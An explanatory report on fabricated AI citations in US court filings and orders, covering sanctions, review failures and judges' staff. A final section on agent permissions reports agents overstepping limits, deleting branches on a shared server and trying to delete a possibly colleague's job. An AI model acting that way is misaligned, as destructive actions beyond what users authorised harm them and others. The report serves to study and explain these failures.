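Under guidelines that the federal court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma updated in January 2026, a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify the cited authority rather than rely on automated output alone.

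### Papers the lawyer had not seen

Alfred Constants, a lawyer in New York, did not even read the briefs filed under his name. He represented LiveVideo.AI, a shell company that had sued the media executive Shari Redstone and others, according to Midpage's *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone* (2025). On the morning of a hearing in February 2025, somebody used his login to file new motion papers electronically. Constants told the judge that a paralegal had prepared them and that he had not written, reviewed or authorised them.

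In *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone*, Moses (2025) reminded the lawyer that using his login to file a paper counts as his signature under Rule 11. Lawyers break the rule if they let others file papers in their names that they have not reviewed. She told him to discuss her order with his client and the paralegal, and threatened to refer him for discipline if it happened again.

The problem recurred in later filings bearing Constants's typed signature, which contained jumbled sentences, irrelevant quotations and a line that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Whoever pasted the chatbot's reply into the brief had left in its introduction. Anyone who read the page would have spotted the line, even without legal knowledge. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) explains that Magistrate Judge Barbara Moses treated such traces as evidence that the lawyer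 had abandoned his duties, but did not consider AI drafting an offence in itself.

In September 2025 a second judge, Dale Ho, adopted her recommendations. He imposed a $10,000 penalty on Constants and the company jointly, referred Constants for discipline and restricted further motions. The company still filed a flurry of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, and Constants admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of them. In June 2026 Ho awarded the defendants $85,056 in fees and costs, and the brief opposing that award also cited invented cases.

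Tricia Lindsay, the lawyer in Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, claimed instead that she had checked everything. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein had found fabricated citations in two of her briefs and asked her to describe in detail how she had written them. Lindsay described her "typical" process, which included looking up case names and reference numbers by hand in legal databases. Gorenstein found that she had obviously not followed this process for these briefs, because a manual check of any of the citations would have shown at once that it was fake or inaccurate, The Volokh Conspiracy reports.

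Lindsay later suggested that AI features in the research service Lexis might have generated the citations, but she did not say which features or give an example. Gorenstein rejected the idea, partly because he saw no evidence that an established research platform produces fabricated citations. That reason is questionable because researchers have found hallucinations in specialised legal tools. But his ruling hardly depends on it, since Lindsay had signed the citations and could not have made the check she described, whatever produced them. She had also filed two more fabricated citations in the Second Circuit after his first order to show cause. He fined her $2,500.

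### Which US lawyers get caught

These cases come mostly from solo and small practices, as do those in a larger sample. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders issued between June 2023 and early October 2025. Pfefferkorn identified the lawyers responsible and looked up the size of their firms. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample included 129 firms and government offices.

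| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days.

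Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the sample even if every lawyer were equally likely to cite fake cases. The finding that 90% of the practices had 25 lawyers or fewer therefore does not show how much the risk varies with firm size. Measuring that would require the number of filings that firms of each size prepare with AI, which nobody has counted. The sample also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and includes some where AI use was suspected but not proven. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

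There is even less evidence for the figures on tools, because a tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five. Lawyers who admit using AI are more likely to name the product than lawyers who deny it, and a court may learn little from a lawyer who will not explain, as Lindsay's case shows.

The sample is also a year old. The download it came from contained about 274 US cases, 160 of which involved self-represented litigants rather than lawyers. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin had recorded a total of 1,116 US cases by June 2026. Pfefferkorn's percentages may not hold for the hundreds of cases recorded since the download.

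### The reasons lawyers give

Schwartz could plead ignorance more credibly than any lawyer after him, because he had never used ChatGPT before and few people in early 2023 knew that it could invent a case. Judge Castel still did not believe that Schwartz had suspected nothing until May. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that Castel could not find the cases either, and failed to find Varghese himself.

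Three years on, lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks. Edwards wrote in the Louisiana case that such ignorance "is no longer an excuse". To find bad faith, Failla did not need proof that Feldman knew the cases he cited were fake. Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a court can find bad faith when a person is aware of a high probability that something is true and avoids finding out.

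Lack of time is another common explanation. Feldman said that he had been too busy to go to the law library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis without a subscription. Failla responded that a lawyer who cannot verify a citation should leave it out. A shorter brief would have harmed his client far less. In May 2026 Jason Greaves, a lawyer for a former Homeland Security official, cited "tight time constraints" to explain why he had used Claude to draft a motion that contained invented quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

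Some lawyers point to the cost of research databases. This is a real grievance, because cost limits how thoroughly a small firm can search for helpful authorities, but it seldom prevents a lawyer from checking whether a reported case exists. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, but he knew of free websites where he could look up a reported case. Feldman complained that many lawyers cannot get into these "walled gardens". Failla accepted that this was technically true but called it a red herring in Feldman's case. The decision Feldman had meant to cite was in the published law reports, and other briefs in the lawsuit gave the correct reference.

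Pfefferkorn is more sympathetic than the judges, though she too holds the lawyer responsible for every word. She notes that heavy caseloads, too few support staff, and illness or caring duties at home led to mistakes long before chatbots. AI tools are meant to ease these pressures, so the lawyers most drawn to them may have the least time to check the output.

Blaming the software has worked no better. Feldman attributed his errors to "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms", according to Mondaq, and Lindsay said that she had relied on technology "not immune to error". Both thereby conceded that the tool could be wrong, which is the reason for checking it. Evasive answers can also count against a lawyer. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a reply brief that AI had largely or entirely drafted, and cited her lack of candour about it as a further reason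 for the sanction.

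## Filings that passed through several lawyers unchecked

A lawyer who works alone, like Feldman in *Flycatcher*, has no colleague to catch a false citation. At a larger firm, several people usually read a brief before it goes to court. In several recent cases, invented citations still reached the court because each lawyer who could have checked them believed that someone else had done so or would.

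### Three assumptions in Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm, claiming that it had wrongly denied or delayed coverage. In April 2025 her two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief with Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. His sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn statements, on file at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show in unusual detail who read what.

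Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial when he wrote an outline for the brief using three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini). He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief. He looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline, which he believed were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a partner there, read the draft and commented on its request and its factual examples. He presumed a cite-check would follow when Copeland's firm finalised the brief. Copeland signed it, assuming the cite-check was complete.

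About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Copeland admitted that he had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to.

Vahedy was careful, but he checked only some of the citations, depending on who had supplied them. Once the checked and unchecked citations were in the same draft, a later reader could not tell them apart. K&L Gates blocked AI tools such as CoCounsel for lawyers who had not completed the firm's training, and neither Vahedy nor Keech had access. But the block applied only to what the firm's own lawyers generated, and the false citations arrived by email from another firm.

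According to the lawyers, several of the false quotations also stated the law more or less correctly. A reader who knew the subject and was following the argument would have found nothing odd in them. The brief half persuaded Wilner, so he went to read the decisions it cited and found the problem.

### What the last reader looks for

In January 2025 an Illinois jury awarded more than $24 million over brain damage that two children had suffered from lead paint in an apartment owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The authority's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 attorneys, challenged the verdict in a long motion. They cited *Mack v. Anderson* as an Illinois Supreme Court decision that allowed evidence about other sources of contamination, but no such case exists. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), Judge Thomas Cushing of the Circuit Court of Cook County traced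 how the citation reached him.

Danielle Malaty, a partner, had used ChatGPT to research and draft parts of the motion. She did not read the cases it supplied. She knew that three other partners would review her work before filing: Daniel Woods, the appellate specialist William O'Connell and Larry Mason, who led the case. Malaty was among the firm's lawyers who had published articles warning about unverified AI output.

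Mason signed the motion. He told Cushing that he had given it a final check for typos and accuracy about the trial, and that nobody expected him to cite-check more than 58 cases. He relied on O'Connell for the law and planned to read the cases when he prepared for oral argument. According to the firm, his assistant filed finished papers using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

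Splitting the work this way made some sense because Mason had been at the trial and could spot a factual mistake that an appellate lawyer would miss. But somebody also had to look up the cited decisions, and Cushing's order doesn't identify anyone who did. LoDuca had read the *Mata* brief in much the same way.

The motion called Mack a Supreme Court decision but cited the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court. A lawyer checking the citation could have noticed the mismatch without opening a database, though one checking for typos probably would not have.

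Mason also said that he had no reason to suspect AI because the firm prohibited it. But according to a letter from the firm's chief operating officer, the ban, which allowed exceptions with prior approval, ended on 12 March 2025, and Mason's motion was filed on 17 March. The new policy permitted AI use if the lawyer reviewed the output meticulously. Malaty broke the ban, because she had started using ChatGPT on the case in January, but by the filing date the ban was no longer a reason to assume that the motion contained no AI text.

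Cushing accepted that Mason could not plausibly read every case his partners cited. But Mason had tried repeatedly at trial to tell the jury about other sources of lead, and had lost each time, so in Cushing's view a reasonable inquiry had to include reading a newly found, favourable case on that dispute. This standard is less demanding for a signer than the one in Park v. Kim, where the Second Circuit expected lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. It is more realistic for a large team and would have caught Mack, but it could have missed most of the motion's other errors.

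### Correcting only what the reader flagged

Wilner then emailed both teams of Lacey's lawyers at about four in the afternoon to say that he could not verify two of their citations. About two hours later they filed a version that replaced those two but left about half a dozen other AI errors. Vahedy had checked the replacements. Keech thought that any problem was probably limited to the citations Wilner had named, and attributed it to trouble uploading the document. The email to Wilner with the new version described the two references as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part of the episode.

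In Chicago, the plaintiffs' lawyer reported on 20 May 2025 that the case Mack seemed to be invented. The firm apologised in June, attributed the error to one attorney's use of AI, and fired Malaty. On 17 July, Mason told Cushing three times that only one case was at issue.

The plaintiffs soon listed 14 places where the motion misdescribed real decisions. For example, it claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a cut in damages in Barry v. Owens-Corning, but the court had refused to reduce the $12 million award. The motion also cited a decision as having reduced a jury's award, though that case had not involved a trial. Two earlier filings in the lawsuit contained about a dozen more errors, including a second invented case.

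Goldberg Segalla blamed AI only for the two invented cases and did not explain the other errors, some of which may be ordinary human mistakes. The cause mattered less to Cushing than the failure to check, because anyone who had read the cited decisions after 20 May would have found the false descriptions.

Once the fault was traced to one lawyer, everything that lawyer had supplied should have been checked, including citations in earlier filings. Malaty had also filed about twelve invalid citations in an unrelated case, and another judge had fined her ten dollars for them the day before the July hearing. She did not tell Cushing about it.

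### Sullivan & Cromwell's two safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had detailed rules on AI. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found false citations in the motion. On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026).

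Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation. The firm also has a general process for reviewing all legal citations. In this case somebody ignored the AI policy, and the general review missed both the AI errors and others that appeared to be at least partly human.

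The failed review is harder to explain than the broken policy. Any lawyer in a hurry can ignore a training module, but a separate citation review is supposed to catch the resulting errors. Dietderich did not describe what the reviewers had done. They may have checked only the format of the citations, opened only some of the decisions, or run out of time on an emergency filing. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

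Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections, and ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* repeated a New York Times figure of around three dozen errors. Neither figure is a count of hallucinations. The schedule attached to the firm's letter has 42 entries covering six filings. Only 21 concern the emergency motion, and the firm attributed none of the errors in the other five filings to AI.

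Some entries for the motion are still serious. One changes the volume, page and year in the citation to a case called Soundview Elite, so that it refers to a different decision. Above the Law notes that some quotations in the motion do not appear in the cases cited for them. However, the firm itself decided which errors to attribute to AI and which to people, and a reader can't tell from a wrong page number which of them produced it.

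### Trust in colleagues and trust in machines

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A commentator in Above the Law suggests something like automation bias, with the unmeasured impression that as AI takes over more of the drafting, lawyers join the process later and edit with a "slightly lighter red pen".

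The evidence for either explanation comes from court records and lawyers' statements, not experiments. The lawyers gave their accounts after judges had challenged them, and assuming that a colleague had checked is easier to admit than indifference. The records also leave out teams whose review worked, so they cannot show how often shared review fails.

Diffusion of responsibility fits the reviewers better than automation bias does. Vahedy, Keech and Mason said they did not know that AI had produced any of the text. They trusted a colleague, and Keech's trust came from years of working with Copeland. Automation bias may describe Copeland and Malaty, who knew where their citations came from and passed them on unchecked. Wilner faulted Copeland for sending the research without disclosing its origin, which he thought had put the other lawyers at risk. If Vahedy had known, he would have had a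 specific reason to check the outline's cases along with his own.

Adding reviewers can make a filing more likely to go unchecked. Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations 90% of the time, because nobody else will, while three lawyers working together each check only a third of the time, because they count on the others. If the three decide independently, the chance that none of them checks is (2/3)³, or about 30%, compared with 10% for the lawyer working alone. Each of the three would have to check about 54% of the time to match the lone lawyer. These rates are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any team in which nobody has been assigned the cite-check.

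### How judges divide the blame

Dietderich took responsibility for the Prince Global motion and did not name the drafter. Judges who have assigned blame have divided it in quite different ways.

| Case | Who had to pay | Who was at fault but paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey v. State Farm (California, 2025) | Both firms jointly, $31,100 | The individual lawyers |
| Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority (Illinois, 2025) | The signer, $10,000; the firm, $49,500 | The drafter |
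| Patent case in Kansas (2026) | The drafter, $5,000; two partners, $6,000 in total; local counsel, $1,000 | The junior lawyer |
| Federal case in Delaware (2026) | Two lawyers, with sanctions of $3,000 | Local counsel |

Wilner called the Lacey brief a "collective debacle" but penalised only the firms, not the individual lawyers, because he found the lawyers' admissions full and sincere. He also threw out the brief and refused the orders Lacey had sought against State Farm, while recognising that she would bear the consequences though she was not to blame.

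Cushing declined to penalise Malaty because the Illinois counterpart of Rule 11 applies to the person who signs a filing, although he described her conduct as a "spree". She had by then lost her job and taken ten hours of courses on AI. He did not penalise Woods or O'Connell either. Illinois appellate courts disagree about whether a judge can hold a firm liable under the rule, but Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility. The two payments total $59,500, which covers the 59.5 hours that the plaintiffs' lawyer spent exposing the errors, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck out the authority's arguments about other sources of lead and about excessive damages.

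If a rule applies only to the lawyers who sign a filing, a drafter who doesn't sign has little to fear from the court, and Cushing advised firms to file papers under the name of the lawyer who did or actively supervised the work. In the Kansas case all five lawyers had signed, so Judge Julie Robinson could weigh each one's part. None of them had verified the cases, which was enough to put all five in breach of Rule 11, according to the National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*. She gave the largest fine to the drafter, who had used ChatGPT during a personal crisis without telling his colleagues. The most junior lawyer received only an admonishment because his supervisors had neither expected nor instructed him to check the substance of the drafter's work, Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake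 legal citations* (2026) reports.

In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a senior New York lawyer asked a local colleague to sign and file a memorandum by a new lawyer working under her. She had not read the cases it cited. The judge found her and the local colleague at fault, and held her supervision of the new lawyer against her. He also remarked that she had fired the new lawyer when she could have used the mistake as a lesson.

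Courts do not always penalize the firm along with the lawyer. In November 2026, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but did not sanction the firm (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*).

Judges disagree most about local counsel. A lawyer from another state usually can't appear in court without a locally admitted partner, who often signs briefs that somebody else wrote. In the federal case in Delaware, also from November 2026, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional-conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, and he was not included in the $3,000 sanctions, according to Keckley (2026). A late draft limits how much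 inquiry is reasonable under Rule 11, but if lateness alone were an excuse, out-of-state lawyers could protect their local partners by sending every brief at the last minute.

Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, was much stricter in June 2026. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, both sides had filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases, and out-of-state lawyers had drafted all of the briefs. The plaintiff's local lawyer, Ridgeway, had discussed the substance of each draft with its author but never checked the citations. After the judge issued an order to show cause, Ridgeway examined every filing on her side and reported herself to the state bar. Aycock appreciated this and found no bad faith. She still sanctioned Ridgeway and warned against acting as a "rubberstamp", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026).

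The city's local lawyer, McClinton, was less involved in the briefs. He had given his out-of-state colleague permission to add his signature, in effect to anything the colleague chose to file, and did not know that the motions were being filed. Aycock disqualified all four lawyers from the case, as Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports.

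## Court orders, official decisions and paid reports that relied on invented sources

A false citation in a brief does limited damage if the judge notices it before ruling. In several recent US cases the judge did not, and the court issued the false text in an order that bound the parties. Demir notes that judges' orders are now among the documented cases of AI hallucination. Some of the false text came from a lawyer for one side who had drafted the order for the judge, and some came from the judge's own staff.

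### How one side's draft becomes the court's order

American trial judges often ask a lawyer, usually one for the winning side, to write a proposed order that sets out the facts, the law and the result. The judge can revise the draft or sign it unchanged. Once the judge signs it and the court enters it in the record, it has the same force as an order the judge wrote.

Having lawyers draft proposed orders saves work for busy judges, and the lawyer already has most of the material in the brief. But this makes it easy to copy a false citation from the brief into the order. Judges read a brief as one side's argument and expect the opponent to attack it. A proposed order usually arrives after the argument is over and is written in the neutral language of a ruling. A judge who already agrees with the result has less reason to question the cases it cites.

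In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam had separated in July 2021, and she moved to Texas. He filed for divorce the next year and served her by publication, meaning through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. The trial court granted the divorce in July 2022. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her before using a public notice. The trial judge denied her request in the order that the appeals court later reviewed.

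According to Watkins (2025), Diana Lynch, the husband's lawyer, appeared to have written the order in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Lynch had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request, so they probably came from there. The appeals court did not determine "who (or what)" had put them in the order, because it reviews errors of law and cannot settle disputed facts.

Shahid pointed out the fake cases in her appeal. Lynch did not respond to this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were to cases that did not exist or had nothing to do with her argument. She used one of the invented cases to ask for legal fees that Georgia's courts had ruled out on appeal for more than 30 years. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

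Nobody established that Lynch had used AI, and Watkins wrote that the court could only speculate. Watkins added in a footnote that the share of bad citations in her brief, 73%, is consistent with a general-purpose language model, citing research in which such models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The comparison is weak because the research measured wrong answers to questions, while the 73% includes real but irrelevant cases. The invented cases in the brief are better evidence of AI use.

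Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that she had overcome this presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictitious. The appeals court vacated, or cancelled, the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It did not decide whether her husband had searched for her properly, because it could not meaningfully review an order that relied on fictitious cases.

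### A prosecutor's draft in a murder case

Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence plus 13 years for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for a firearm offence. She asked a court in Clayton County, Georgia, for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft the state's briefs against the request and a proposed order denying it. The trial judge denied the request on 12 September 2025 in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

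Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court. At the hearing in March 2026, the justices asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the version of the order she gave the trial judge. She said she did not believe so, and that her order "was revised". The justices replied that the same cases were in her own brief. Nine days later, she filed an affidavit admitting that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order and had not independently verified the citations (Land, 2026, *Payne v. State*).

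Her remark about revision has some support. Law & Crime reports that Leslie's proposed order, which Court TV obtained, was 37 pages long and that the order the judge issued was 33. Formatting could explain part of the difference. But if the judge or a clerk edited the draft, they did not remove the false citations. Mason's final read in the Chicago lead-paint case also did not remove false citations.

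The Supreme Court first listed nine citations in the order that were fictitious or did not support the points they were cited for. Leslie later found one more in her own review and the justices found another in theirs, bringing the total to at least 11. Leslie also identified other bad citations in her trial court brief and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. The justices complained that uncovering the misconduct and deciding what to do about it had taken significant time and had kept them from Payne's appeal.

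In May 2026 the higher court vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without using a draft from either side's lawyers. That restriction applies only to Payne's case, but Land urged trial judges in other cases to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them. The higher court also barred Leslie from practising before it for six months.

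It also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented on this point, reasoning that a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff and that this one had already apologised and disciplined Leslie. The majority answered that Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf. Law firms whose lawyers file false citations raise the same question of how far an employer should be held responsible for a mistake it did not know about.

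Payne's conviction still stands, and the trial court may deny her a new trial again. Nearly eight months passed between the flawed order and the ruling that cancelled it, and the Supreme Court has not yet considered whether her trial was fair.

A third Georgia case followed on 10 June 2026. Three Black former employees of Henry County Schools had sued over alleged race discrimination, and a trial judge had refused to dismiss their suits. The plaintiffs' lawyer drafted the judge's order, which relied on at least one hallucinated case. The Court of Appeals called it "troubling" that a lawyer had submitted the order and "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The appeals court reversed part of the decision and told the judge to reconsider the claims under Title VII, the federal law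 against job discrimination. The order contained several other legal mistakes, so the hallucinated case may not have decided the appeal.

Three such orders in one state do not show that Georgia's judges are unusually careless, since judges elsewhere also sign drafts by lawyers.

### Drafts by an intern and a law clerk

Federal judges who write rulings without help from the parties still rely on drafts from their law clerks, who are often recent graduates, and many judges also take student interns. On 23 July 2025, two federal judges in different states withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Both later confirmed that someone on their staff had used a chatbot or similar AI tool.

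On 30 June, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him that the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that they had not been accused of making. In one, CorMedix had supposedly "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". The opinion also included quotations that were not in the decisions it cited for them and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to a letter to Neals from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

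These errors were more serious than a false citation for a correct rule. Investors in such lawsuits typically claim that a company's public statements misled them, so an invented statement amounts to invented evidence. The misstated outcomes also all favoured the investors. CorMedix wanted the judge to dismiss the suit, and the opinion said other courts had refused to dismiss similar suits that they had in fact dismissed.

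Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one on 19 August, denying the company's motion to dismiss. In October, Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had not told anyone, and had broken both the judge's rule against using generative AI and the law school's policy. Neals's staff normally reviewed each draft several times and checked its citations, but this one was mistakenly entered on the docket, the court's official record of the case, without those checks.

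On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity programmes in public schools while the lawsuit was at an early stage. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and relied on declarations from four people who did not appear in the record, as Grassley (2025) set out in a separate letter to Wingate. It also referred to a case that does not exist, according to News From The States' *US Senate Chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain*.

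The state's lawyers raised the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. Wingate (2025) later wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket. He gave almost the same explanation as Neals, that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual reviews.

Both judges described the main failure as human error in releasing a draft too early. That explanation is fair but incomplete. A review might have caught the invented material, but neither judge said who had put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself. Those details matter because an order takes effect through the judge's authority. If Wingate had read the order and missed the declarations from people unconnected to the case, he would need a different remedy than if a clerk had posted it without his knowledge.

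### What the judges changed

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one that bars clerks and interns from using it for legal research and drafting. He also said he had strengthened his review process. He distinguished generative AI from ordinary research tools, in which some AI is now unavoidable. A written rule is harder to overlook, but the intern had also broken what Neals called the law school's strict policy, and Goldberg Segalla's ban had not stopped Malaty.

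A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before it goes to Wingate, and staff must print the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. His letter does not mention a ban on AI. Printing the cases is a sensible safeguard against invented precedents, because they will not be on Westlaw. It would not have caught the misquoted statute or the four declarations, which a reviewer must check against the statute's text and the case file. A second reader is also useful for work done without AI, such as Wingate's letter, which twice gives the case number with the wrong year.

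A more basic problem with both sets of changes is that the judges already had review procedures, and the drafts were docketed without going through them. Adding reviews does not help if staff can still docket an unreviewed draft. Requiring a signed record of the review before the clerk's office accepts an order would address that directly. Neither judge described such a rule, though Wingate's packet of printed cases could serve the purpose if staff refused to docket an order without it.

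The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. It allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI tools and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals's ban is stricter, and he described it as a stopgap until the courts adopt permanent rules.

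### Replacing an order without explaining it

Both judges withdrew their flawed rulings within a day of hearing about the errors, but took three months to explain the mistakes. Mississippi asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket and clarify what had happened. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and writing that "[n]o further explanation is warranted". He explained the clerk's use of Perplexity on 21 October, after Grassley had demanded answers.

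Grassley contrasted this with how courts treat lawyers. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities got into a brief. Wingate had given the parties much less explanation. He later defended the word "clerical," saying it meant that staff had failed to confirm information, not that the core legal reasoning or the result was wrong.

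That defence is hard to assess because the parties can judge a ruling only by the reasons it gives. When those reasons include testimony from people who are not in the case, the losing side cannot tell whether the judge would have ruled the same way without it. A judge may well reach the same result after removing the false material, and Wingate knew his own reasons better than anyone. The Georgia appeals court ordered a new hearing for Shahid, who was in a similar position, while Wingate replaced his order in a day.

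The judges also took the original rulings off the public docket. Both said they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite a flawed draft in a later case. That concern is reasonable, since Westlaw and Lexis briefly treated the invented opinion in *Mata* as genuine, but a clear label on each withdrawn ruling would have addressed it. Grassley thought that removing the rulings hid how much had changed. In both cases the lawyers had attached the original ruling to their own filings, so a copy remained in the case record.

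Grassley wrongly told Neals that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote on page 10 of the new opinion, which states that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. The footnote mentions neither the errors nor ChatGPT, so readers would not learn from it why the draft was a problem.

### Who can get a false ruling or report corrected

In both federal cases, a lawyer for the losing side read the ruling closely and found the errors. One defendant was a state government, and the other was a company represented by a large law firm. Shahid also found the fake cases in her order, but she could appeal only because the appeals court gave her permission. People who can't afford a lawyer may never learn that a case cited against them does not exist. The winning side has little reason to point it out, especially if its own lawyer wrote the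 order.

Relying on opponents and judges to catch invented sources also shifts work to people who did not create the problem. Liu and colleagues observe that when filers do not verify their citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to, and that courts consider them badly placed to do it. When a judge signs a lawyer's draft or an intern's research without catching the invented sources, the only remaining check is whatever the losing party can pay for.

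Still, a court case offers more protection against invented sources than most other settings where people rely on written research. A government department that pays a consultant for a report usually has no opponent with a reason to challenge the footnotes. The consultant wants the client to accept the work, and officials may read only the summary and recommendations. Errors then come to light only if the department publishes the report and an outsider who knows the subject, such as an academic, happens to read it.

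The remedies also differ. An appeals court can cancel an order and require a new decision, as it did for Shahid and Payne. A client who discovers invented sources in a report can ask for corrections or a refund, depending on the contract, but a refund does not undo a policy already based on the report. The same difficulty arises when an official body, such as a police force, supplies false information for someone else's decision. The people affected may not see the information until the decision has taken effect, and a decision about a single event can't usefully be reversed once the event is over.

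A report's recommendations or an official decision may still be right despite invented sources, because other evidence may support them. Checking this requires removing the false material and considering whether the rest is enough. In court, a judge can be ordered to do this. A consultant that reviews its own report has an interest in finding that the conclusions still hold, so the client would do better to ask someone else.

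## How AI agents ask for permission, and how often they exceed it

Unlike the chatbots in the court cases, an AI agent can send a message or make a payment itself. Whether anyone gets a chance to stop it first depends on how the developer and the user have set it up.

### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To build an agent, a developer gives the model a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that deletes messages, and explains how to request each. A request, known as a tool call, names the tool and supplies the details, for example "delete" and the reference numbers of 40 emails.

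A program around the model, called a harness, picks out each tool call the model writes and runs it with whatever access the user has granted. The harness adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

The model can act on the mailbox only through the harness, which can block a call or hold it until the user approves. If the harness runs every call automatically, a bad one takes effect moments after the model writes it.

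### Limits in words and limits in software

An instruction not to delete anything is part of the text the model reads, so it makes deletion less likely but cannot prevent it. To prevent deletion, a user can connect the agent to the mailbox through a login without deletion rights, and the mailbox will then reject any delete call the model makes.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional software defines permissions exactly, while agents receive theirs largely in ordinary language. Such language can leave the limits of a permission unclear, as in two examples that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate working copies of a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though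 the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

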